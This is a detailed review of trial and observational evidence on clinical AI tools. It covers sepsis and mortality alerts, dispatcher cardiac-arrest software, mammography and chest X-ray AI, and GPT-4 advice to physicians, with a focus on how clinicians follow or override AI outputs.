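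In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter hospital stays among patients whose TREWS alerts a clinician had confirmed. At the same hospitals, sepsis patients had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or left it unanswered.

Clinicians did not confirm alerts at random, so better survival after confirmed alerts does not prove that confirming them saves lives. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for sepsis patients who lacked typical symptoms, were severely ill in other ways, or set off the alert in the evening or at night. Some of those patients would have done worse even with different software or none. A confirmation may also record a decision the physician had already made. A physician who suspects sepsis and is about to order antibiotics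 when the alert appears would have treated the patient quickly anyway. The researchers' statistical adjustments could not account for that suspicion.

A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Another reason to want one is that Suchi Saria, one of the researchers who assessed TREWS, also founded Bayesian Health, the company that worked on it, according to Scientific American.

Boussina and colleagues compared all sepsis patients at two emergency departments before and after the launch of COMPOSER, rather than comparing confirmed with unconfirmed alerts. COMPOSER labels a patient "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm when the data look unlike anything in its training set. In the five months after launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. A statistical model projected that 11.4% would have died without the alert, which gives the study's main result, a reduction of 1.9 percentage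 points.

But mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so only 0.8 points of the reduction were observed. The other 1.1 points depend on the projection that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The result is encouraging, but another five months of data could easily have changed it.

The largest randomised test used a much simpler alert. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), Arabi and colleagues introduced sepsis screening on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia at randomly chosen dates. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It went to the nurse and the physician, who had been trained in how to respond. NEJM Clinician notes that they had to acknowledge it. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening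 Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that among 60,055 patients, fewer died in hospital within 90 days with screening than without it.

This trial provides better evidence than the TREWS and COMPOSER studies, but it ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the pandemic may have affected early and late wards differently. A larger share of patients in the unscreened group set off the hidden alert (17.6% against 14.6%), so they may have been somewhat sicker. Critical Care Reviews adds that even a small reduction in deaths matters at this scale, but hospitals should weigh it against harm from unnecessary antibiotics and other consequences of false alarms.

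The wider evidence also generally supports alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system. Most research on machine-learning alerts has measured only their accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies measured effects on care or patients. One of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, found that 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

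*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed the staggered introduction of a more general deterioration alert in Korean hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, 6.7% died in hospital with the system and 9.8% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 22% lower with the system. Among patients who set off an alert, doctors stepped up antibiotics only 2.6 hours sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the alert saved lives, it apparently did so in some other way. The hospitals did not introduce it at random, so other improvements may explain part of the fall in deaths.

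### A warning from an electrocardiogram

The strongest evidence that an AI alert can reduce deaths comes from *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The trial tested software that uses an electrocardiogram, a routine recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying from any cause. It randomised 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan under the care of 39 physicians. If a patient in the alert group scored higher than 95% of a reference population, the physician received a warning and a report. The software also scored the control patients, but their physicians did not see the results.

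Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate runs from 1% to 30%, so the benefit could be trivial or large. According to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, the software flagged about 9% of patients in each group. Among flagged patients, 16% died in the alert group and 23% in the control group, which is one fewer death for roughly every 14 alerts. Most of the overall difference came from flagged patients, as one would expect if the alerts caused it.

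How the warnings did so is less clear. They flagged a risk of death rather than a particular disease to treat. Flagged patients received more intensive care when their physicians saw the warning, but Lin and colleagues write that the exact mechanism is still unexplained. Deaths from heart disease among flagged patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but this was probably a difference between only about 16 deaths and one or two.

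The same physicians also treated both groups. They may have learned from the warnings to watch control patients more closely, which would hide some of the benefit. They may also have given flagged patients intensive-care beds that would otherwise have gone to control patients, which would exaggerate the benefit. Many of the authors could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, includes no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary result.

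Trials of related alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) tested giving hospital physicians AI reports on whether a patient's heart was pumping weakly. Physicians ordered a heart ultrasound, which can check for this, for 17.1% of patients with the reports and 17.3% without them. Deaths did not differ significantly either.

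An alert for heart attacks sped up treatment. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) summarises a 43,234-patient trial of software for spotting heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. The median time from arrival until doctors opened the artery was 82 minutes for emergency patients with the alert and 96 minutes for those without it.

### Cardiac arrest on the emergency line

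Someone whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes, so an emergency dispatcher has to recognise a cardiac arrest from what the caller says and then talk the caller through giving compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software in Copenhagen that transcribes the call and recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability rises above a set threshold, the software displays a prominent warning on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can ignore the warning or immediately send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle.

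Over 169,049 calls, including 1,110 cardiac arrests, the software caught more arrests than the dispatchers but raised many more false alarms.

| Measure | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The trial randomly showed or hid the warnings. Among the 654 confirmed cardiac arrests in the analysis, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the warning and 90.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest either way. On average, they recognised it 20 seconds after the warning appeared or, when the warning was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

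Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. The timing supports this, because those 20 seconds would have largely disappeared if dispatchers had acted as soon as they saw a warning. The recognition rates are weaker evidence. The trial's planned sample size assumed a gain of 10 percentage points, but recognition in the control group was already 90.5%, so even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from a 2-point decline to a 7-point gain, so a modest benefit remains possible.

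Full compliance with the alerts would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests across both groups, but also to send 1,519 more full emergency responses. That is about 28 extra responses per extra arrest recognised, and a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. Many people would accept that increase if early compressions saved several of the 54 patients, but the trial did not measure survival, and an ambulance on a false alarm is unavailable to someone else.

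The dispatchers had some reason to be wary, since about four in five warnings were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software didn't explain its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues regret not training the dispatchers more. They also suggest that dispatchers may have applied what they learned from earlier warnings to calls without a warning, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

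### Which designs changed care

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital where stronger prescribing alerts had far more effect. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Part of this gap may reflect the seriousness of the errors, since the paper recommends reserving mandatory alerts for drugs a patient must not be given. But the hospital issued 52,146 reminders, which stopped only 517 prescriptions and were probably not worth the interruption.

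Sending alerts to someone with the time and duty to respond also seems to help. COMPOSER's alerts went to nurses because they open patients' charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once. For more than half of the alerts, nurses responded that they would notify a physician immediately. Even Epic's first sepsis model may have been useful when its alerts went to suitable staff. Tarabichi and colleagues sent them to pharmacists as well as physicians in a small randomised trial at one centre, and Boussina and colleagues report that patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following 28 days.

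A clear next step probably matters too. The heart-attack alert called for an urgent procedure that hospitals already had teams to perform, while the report of a weakly pumping heart left the physician to decide whether to order another test. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Copenhagen dispatchers had a clear next step and the mortality warning in Taiwan didn't provide one. Nobody randomised these features separately, and the alerts differed in many other ways.

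Care can improve without a measurable drop in deaths. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, software paged clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was about to miss recommended treatment. Clinicians placed all the recommended orders for 29.6% of patients with the pages and 21.1% without them, but mortality was nearly the same, at 8.4% and 8.3%. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) tested near-real-time measurement of care quality instead of an alert. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance with the American quality measure for sepsis rose from 70.1% to 82.9%, with no significant effect on mortality.

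Both trials were too small to rule out a worthwhile reduction in deaths. The paging trial had about 700 patients per group and could easily have missed a fall of two percentage points in the death rate. Clinicians in that trial stopped antibiotics early about as often with the pages as without them, which is some evidence that the extra orders did not go mainly to patients without an infection.

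## AI readings of medical images

A radiologist who gets an AI reading is already looking at the same image, so the reading is harder to overlook than an alert that has to interrupt a clinician's other work. How well the radiologist weighs the reading therefore matters most. The largest trials concern mammography, the use of X-rays to screen women without symptoms for breast cancer. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, so software can be used at several points in the process.

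### Where the AI reading enters

| Use | What the software does | Where a person can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Decides whether one or two radiologists read the exam | At the reading, by recalling a low-risk woman or clearing a high-risk one |
| Replacing a reader | Gives one of the two independent verdicts | At arbitration, when its verdict and the radiologist's differ |
| Marking suspicious areas | Outlines a spot, either from the start or after the radiologist's own reading | At the reading, by judging the marked spot harmless |
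| Showing a probability | Displays a percentage for each condition | In the final estimate, by moving little or not at all towards the AI's figure |

The software sorts images for one or two readings before anyone opens them. A radiologist reading alone can disagree with the software about a patient, but cannot supply a second reading.

When AI replaces one of two radiologists, arbitrators override it only when it disagrees with the remaining radiologist. If both miss the same cancer, nobody reviews the case. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this arrangement on the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, with 22 readers settling the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. A radiologist plus AI did no worse than two radiologists, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators rejected false alarms from the AI, but they also overruled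 it on some women whose cancers were found later.

Software can show its marks on an image from the start or only after the radiologist has given an opinion. Radiologists are more likely to follow the software's mistakes if they see the marks from the start. Researchers have studied this risk by deliberately including wrong software readings of mammograms.

When the AI gives a probability, it is unclear what counts as an override. A radiologist who would have said 20% but settles on 40% after seeing the AI's 70% has partly followed the advice.

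### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on sorting and marking comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results.

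In the AI group described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each exam with a low or intermediate risk score, and two read each high-risk exam. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
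| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which also found that AI reduced the screen-reading workload by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed only to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond the smallest size class (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive results, not as statistical tests.

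The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if just as many women develop an interval cancer. The rates in the table imply that the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. With the control group's interval cancer rate, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

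Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer two years early may save a woman's life, but if the cancer would never have harmed her, she is treated unnecessarily. It is not yet possible to tell from MASAI how many of the extra cancers were of each kind. The workload result doesn't have this ambiguity. Radiologists did a little over half the usual reading, and the women screened were, as far as anyone can tell, no worse off.

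### The German safety net

MASAI compared whole workflows, so its results do not show how often a mark changed a radiologist's mind. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happened in PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists in the study chose for each exam whether to use an AI-supported viewer.

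The software tagged 57% of exams as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it used what the developers call a safety net. The radiologist first read the exam without help. If the radiologist called it normal, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The software gave no assessment of the remaining exams, about four in ten.

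The safety-net prompt appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their assessment 1,077 times (48%). Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 prompts. The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that they would otherwise have gone undetected, which may be slightly too strong because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were right.

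Radiologists overrode the "normal" tag much less often. They sent 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged exams in the AI group (5%) to a consensus meeting. This led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with about one for every seven across the whole AI group. The 20 women benefited from a human reader. But radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on tagged exams, compared with 30 seconds on exams where the AI gave no opinion, and they might have found more cancers if they had read more slowly.

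After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls were about equal (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because the raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the raw recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4). Some radiologists had used the AI viewer to read the exams tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious cases in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Their checks support the correction, and the safety net's 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. But the study is observational, and the author affiliations include Vara, which makes the software.

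More than half of the increase in detections was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The detection rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

### Other screening studies

Results vary with the workflow. In ScreenTrustCAD, an older Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found no overall change in detection (a ratio of 1.01) or recalls (1.00).

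That average may understate how well AI performs, because it includes studies that ran software on old mammograms. In those studies, a woman flagged only by the AI had not been recalled at the time, so any cancer she had was counted only if it was diagnosed later.

Image-reading software, like sepsis alerts, can behave differently once a hospital installs it. Google's mammography system had higher sensitivity than the first human reader on 115,973 old British mammograms (54% against 44%), with slightly lower specificity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold.

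*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that used AI scores to decide who gets a further test. The trial, which reported results in December 2026, involved women whose mammograms looked normal but whom the AI rated as high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure" seen in the others. This strongly supports scanning these women, but it does not show that AI selects them better than some other risk score would, because the trial compared only women the AI had already selected.

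England launched a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Why a workflow can tolerate imperfect readers

German radiologists rejected more than half of the AI safety net's prompts, but the screening programme still seems to have found more cancers. This can happen because much of what AI contributes to screening does not depend on how well each radiologist weighs its advice.

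Double reading of 10,000 screening exams takes 20,000 readings. If software sends 9,000 of those exams to one radiologist each and 1,000 to two, the total falls to 11,000, a 45% reduction. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the MASAI trial sent about 90% of exams to a single reader. Nearly all of the trial's workload reduction therefore follows from this sorting.

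Now suppose that ten of the 60 cancers are among the 9,000 exams, and that single reading misses one that a second radiologist would have caught. If the software also marks five cancers that the radiologists would otherwise have overlooked, they need to act on only one of those marks to make up for the missed cancer. They could wrongly dismiss the other four, a harmful override rate of 80%, and the programme would still find as many cancers as before with little more than half the work.

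Screening trials compare AI-supported reading with reading by two unaided radiologists. That is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to buy the software, but it is a much easier standard to meet than the best possible use of the radiologist's and the AI's opinions together.

### An experiment with chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and had them judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each condition, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether to treat or follow up.

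Every radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. In the largest part of the experiment, 159 radiologists saw different patients under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it.

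Medical records seldom establish what a chest X-ray showed, so in their experiment Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results also held when they built this standard in several other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own estimates were 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. They also had useful information that the AI lacked, since access to the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the expert standard.

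Gains and losses cancel out in the average. AI improved radiologists' readings when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when it gave an intermediate probability. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the readings of those who had been confident, and usually right, that a condition was absent.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Agarwal and colleagues worked out how radiologists should have used the AI's number by comparing them with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest when written in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

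Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6, meaning it is six times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. The ideal reader multiplies 0.25 by 6 and gets odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. A radiologist who gives the logarithm of the ratio only half its due weight multiplies by the square root of 6 instead and gets a probability of 38%.

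The general form of the model is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds).

The ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, which means the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own evidence nearly its full weight. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would end at 32%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analyses the same data and also finds that radiologists give the AI too little weight.

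Underweighting explains why AI helped less than it could have, but not why it sometimes did harm. A radiologist who should raise an estimate from 20% to 60% but stops at 32% still moves in the right direction. If this were the only mistake, seeing the AI's number would never make radiologists less accurate on average, whatever the number was.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The harm seems to come from a separate mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists behaved as if the AI's assessment were independent of their own. The two assessments overlap because they are based on the same X-ray. If both rate the X-ray as suspicious because of the same shadow, the AI's assessment adds little to the radiologist's.

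This mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a clear shadow and estimates a 50% chance, and the AI gives 40%. Taken alone, the AI's 40% is evidence for the condition, because it is twice the usual rate. But the AI might normally give 80% for an X-ray with a shadow like this one. In that case, 40% is a sign that the shadow is probably something else, and the ideal reader might lower the estimate to 40%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent and applies the weights above raises it to 56%.

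When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while the ideal reader would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap should affect the radiologist's assessment. In 25% of readings, it should still move the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and AI cut the average gap from the expert standard by 9.5 percentage points. In 52%, it might make the radiologist overshoot, and the gap grew by 3.2 points. In the other 23%, it should move the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the gap grew by 4.2 points. Weighted by how common the groups are, these changes average out to almost zero, which is the puzzling overall result.

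Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This does not fit the simpler explanation that fear of lawsuits makes them willing to raise an estimate but not to lower one.

I would not lean on the exact weights, though.

The ideal reader's answers come from a statistical model that infers what each radiologist knew from the probabilities they reported, and Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis. They first released the paper in 2023, using an algorithm from 2019. A newer algorithm might give fewer of the intermediate probabilities that worsened the radiologists' readings. The radiologists saw 50 worked examples beforehand but got no feedback on their own cases, so the experiment does not show the effect of months of practice.

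The result may help explain why PRAIM's software did better. The software gave no recommendation on exams where its confidence was low, and advice in such cases worsened the X-ray readers' performance. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies differ in many other ways.

### Dividing cases between reader and AI

If radiologists are bad at combining their own readings with the AI's, a hospital could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The policy uses the AI's estimated probability of opacity to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. They counted $10 for each human reading and set a cost for each missed diagnosis.

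A policy that divides cases between AI and radiologists leaves almost all of them to the AI when a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. When a missed diagnosis costs a great deal, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. The policy results in fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case, and saves about $4.90 per patient. Combining the two added little because AI alone did better than radiologists with AI, even on the cases where its advice helped them. If radiologists were ideal readers, the policy would send many more cases to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

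The argument is convincing for the radiologists in this experiment, but it has gaps. The policy handles one condition at a time. If the AI's predictions confidently rule out airspace opacity but are uncertain about the heart, someone still has to read the X-ray. Radiologists may also read differently if they know they receive only cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain. If training could teach them to allow for overlapping evidence, the case for withholding the AI's prediction from them would weaken.

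PRAIM tested the idea on a larger scale, but only in simulation. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if no radiologist had read the exams that the AI tagged normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls were 15% lower. However, in the actual study radiologists found cancer in 20 women whose exams the AI had tagged normal.

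Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the X-ray study, and the physician Eric Topol have argued for dividing the work between radiologists and AI more generally. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

### Unexplained disagreement in a hospital

Experiments show how far radiologists move towards an AI's answer, but not what they do in their daily work when it contradicts them. The most detailed account of that is an older study, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022). The researchers spent ten months from January 2019 watching 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital make more than 1,000 diagnoses.

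In all three departments, radiologists formed an opinion before opening the AI's result, which came without reasons. The result differed from their opinion in most cases, and they often had to guess what the software had detected.

Only the lung specialists regularly changed their diagnoses. When the AI marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist who saw three unexpected marks rejected one and added the other two to the report. The checking took time, but the specialists thought it was worthwhile because they knew how easy it is to miss a small nodule.

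Breast specialists mostly dismissed the software's marks after a quick look. They read images from more than 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes on each patient, and the software kept flagging harmless scars and calcium deposits. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. In the children's department, software estimated the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. It gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, while the radiologists compared the X-ray with reference pictures one year apart. When the radiologists disagreed with the software, they could only look at the same image again, and they rarely changed their minds.

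Lebovitz and colleagues regard the lung department as the one where people and AI really worked together. That is a fair description of the effort its radiologists made, but the researchers had no long-term patient outcomes, so it is unclear whether the department's overrides were better. Quickly dismissing the marks on mammograms may have been sensible if most were false alarms. The contrast is still useful because radiologists in all three departments were well disposed towards AI but differed in whether they had the time and images to check a surprising answer.

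Later field data suggest that such habits change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 389 radiologists reading 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a health system that introduced AI in stages from August 2019. When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. When it found one, they rejected the finding 30% of the time in the first year and 12% by the second.

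Radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and death rates barely changed, which does not settle the question. Clot-detection software in published research has had a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 86%. If one scan in ten shows a clot, such software would give roughly 88 correct and 126 false warnings per 1,000 scans, and a perfect reader would reject about 59% of the warnings. Radiologists who reject only 12% are therefore either using a much more specific product or accepting many false alarms, which can put patients who have no clot on blood thinners.

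Radiologists who examined about 26% of the alerts by hovering over them agreed with the AI's positive findings most often, at 91%. Those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed 81% of the time. Radiologists who examine few alerts can therefore have the same override rate as those who examine many.

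## Language-model advice to physicians

A physician using a conversational language model such as ChatGPT chooses what to ask, gets reasons along with an answer, and can reply with objections. A sepsis alert or a breast-cancer score comes in the same form every time, whether or not the clinician wants it.

All three differences carry risks. The model works only with what the physician types, so its advice won't account for a symptom the physician leaves out. The model's reasons can help a physician spot a mistake, but they can also make a wrong answer persuasive. If the physician disputes an answer, the model may correct a mistake or abandon a right answer.

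In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) recorded what physicians typed when they could question ChatGPT freely about treating a heart attack. Many pasted in the case or the question unchanged. Others asked about guidelines or compared drugs. One asked the model to confirm that a drug was unsuitable, and another asked why it had left out a class of heart drugs. Physicians who ask such different questions will get different advice about the same patient.

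Following and overriding are also harder to tell apart when the advice comes in a conversation. A physician who reads five suggested diagnoses, adopts the second and ignores the rest has done some of both. Most trials therefore compare the quality of final answers instead of counting overrides.

### Plain access to a chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 American physicians in late 2023 to work with or without GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Both groups could use ordinary references such as Google. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients.

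For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

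All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had consulted GPT-4, so a failure to use it does not explain why physicians with GPT-4 did so much worse than GPT-4 alone. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not test these explanations.

The scoring may explain part of the gap. Everett and colleagues, who later reused the cases and the scoring scheme, describe a 19-point scale that gives four points for the final diagnosis and next steps and 15 for plausible alternatives and well-chosen evidence. A language model can write out these alternatives and evidence in seconds, while a physician with about nine minutes per case may not write them all down. The 92% score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-4 would have diagnosed these patients better.

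A second trial by Goh's team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about patient care, which often have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who sees a large spot on a lung scan may order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans if the patient has a short life expectancy. In the trial, 92 physicians received five written cases, with the information revealed in stages.

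In one trial, physicians scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, and the estimated benefit was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, but it produced only 25 answers, too few to rule out a difference of several points in either direction between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it.

Some of the benefit came from longer answers, which tended to score higher because graders gave credit for correct content and deducted nothing for errors. Adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. Raters judged that 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it could cause severe harm, so the higher scores do not seem to have come with more dangerous mistakes.

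It is unclear why GPT-4 helped in the second trial and not in the first. The gain in the second trial was largest on its diagnostic questions, at about 12 points. This counts against one possible explanation, that a physician can add a forgotten step to a treatment plan without giving anything up, whereas a new diagnosis competes with the physician's own.

### Changing an answer after seeing advice

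Unlike the two trials above, a study by Goh, Bunning and colleagues recorded physicians' answers before they saw advice from GPT-4. The 50 physicians all worked on the same case. They watched an actor describe feeling tired and short of breath after a walk, looked at the patient's electrocardiogram and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer they got advice from GPT-4 and could change the answer. Everyone saw the same prepared advice for the first two questions, and they questioned ChatGPT themselves for the other two.

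Half the physicians saw a white man play the patient, and half saw a Black woman. With the advice, physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. The advice helped both groups about equally and did not close the gap between them.

The right answer to the first question was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. At first, 12% of physicians chose this, 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Many of the later gains came from this question.

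Physicians were willing to change their first answers, which was good for the patient because the advice was right. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the mistake most physicians had made without advice. That recommendation would have reassured the 62% and might have misled the 12%. A later trial studied this danger by planting errors in ChatGPT's advice. The original experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so reconsidering alone may explain some of the improvement.

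### A system built for collaboration

Everett and colleagues tried to fix what went wrong in the first trial. They gave GPT-4 long instructions to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the clinician's and invite discussion. The comparison, which they call a synthesis, lists the candidate diagnoses and shows whether the clinician, the AI or both proposed each one. It also briefly critiques each diagnosis, giving the evidence for and against it.

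In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six of the earlier trial's cases. In one arm, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering and could then ask for the synthesis. In the other, 43 answered alone, pasted their answers into the system, read its analysis and the synthesis, and then kept or revised their answers.

Clinicians scored 85% overall with the AI first and 82% with it second, close to the AI's own average of 87%. The unaided score of 75% comes from the first answers of the clinicians who later got a second opinion, not from a separate control group, so their improvement includes any gain from looking at the case again.

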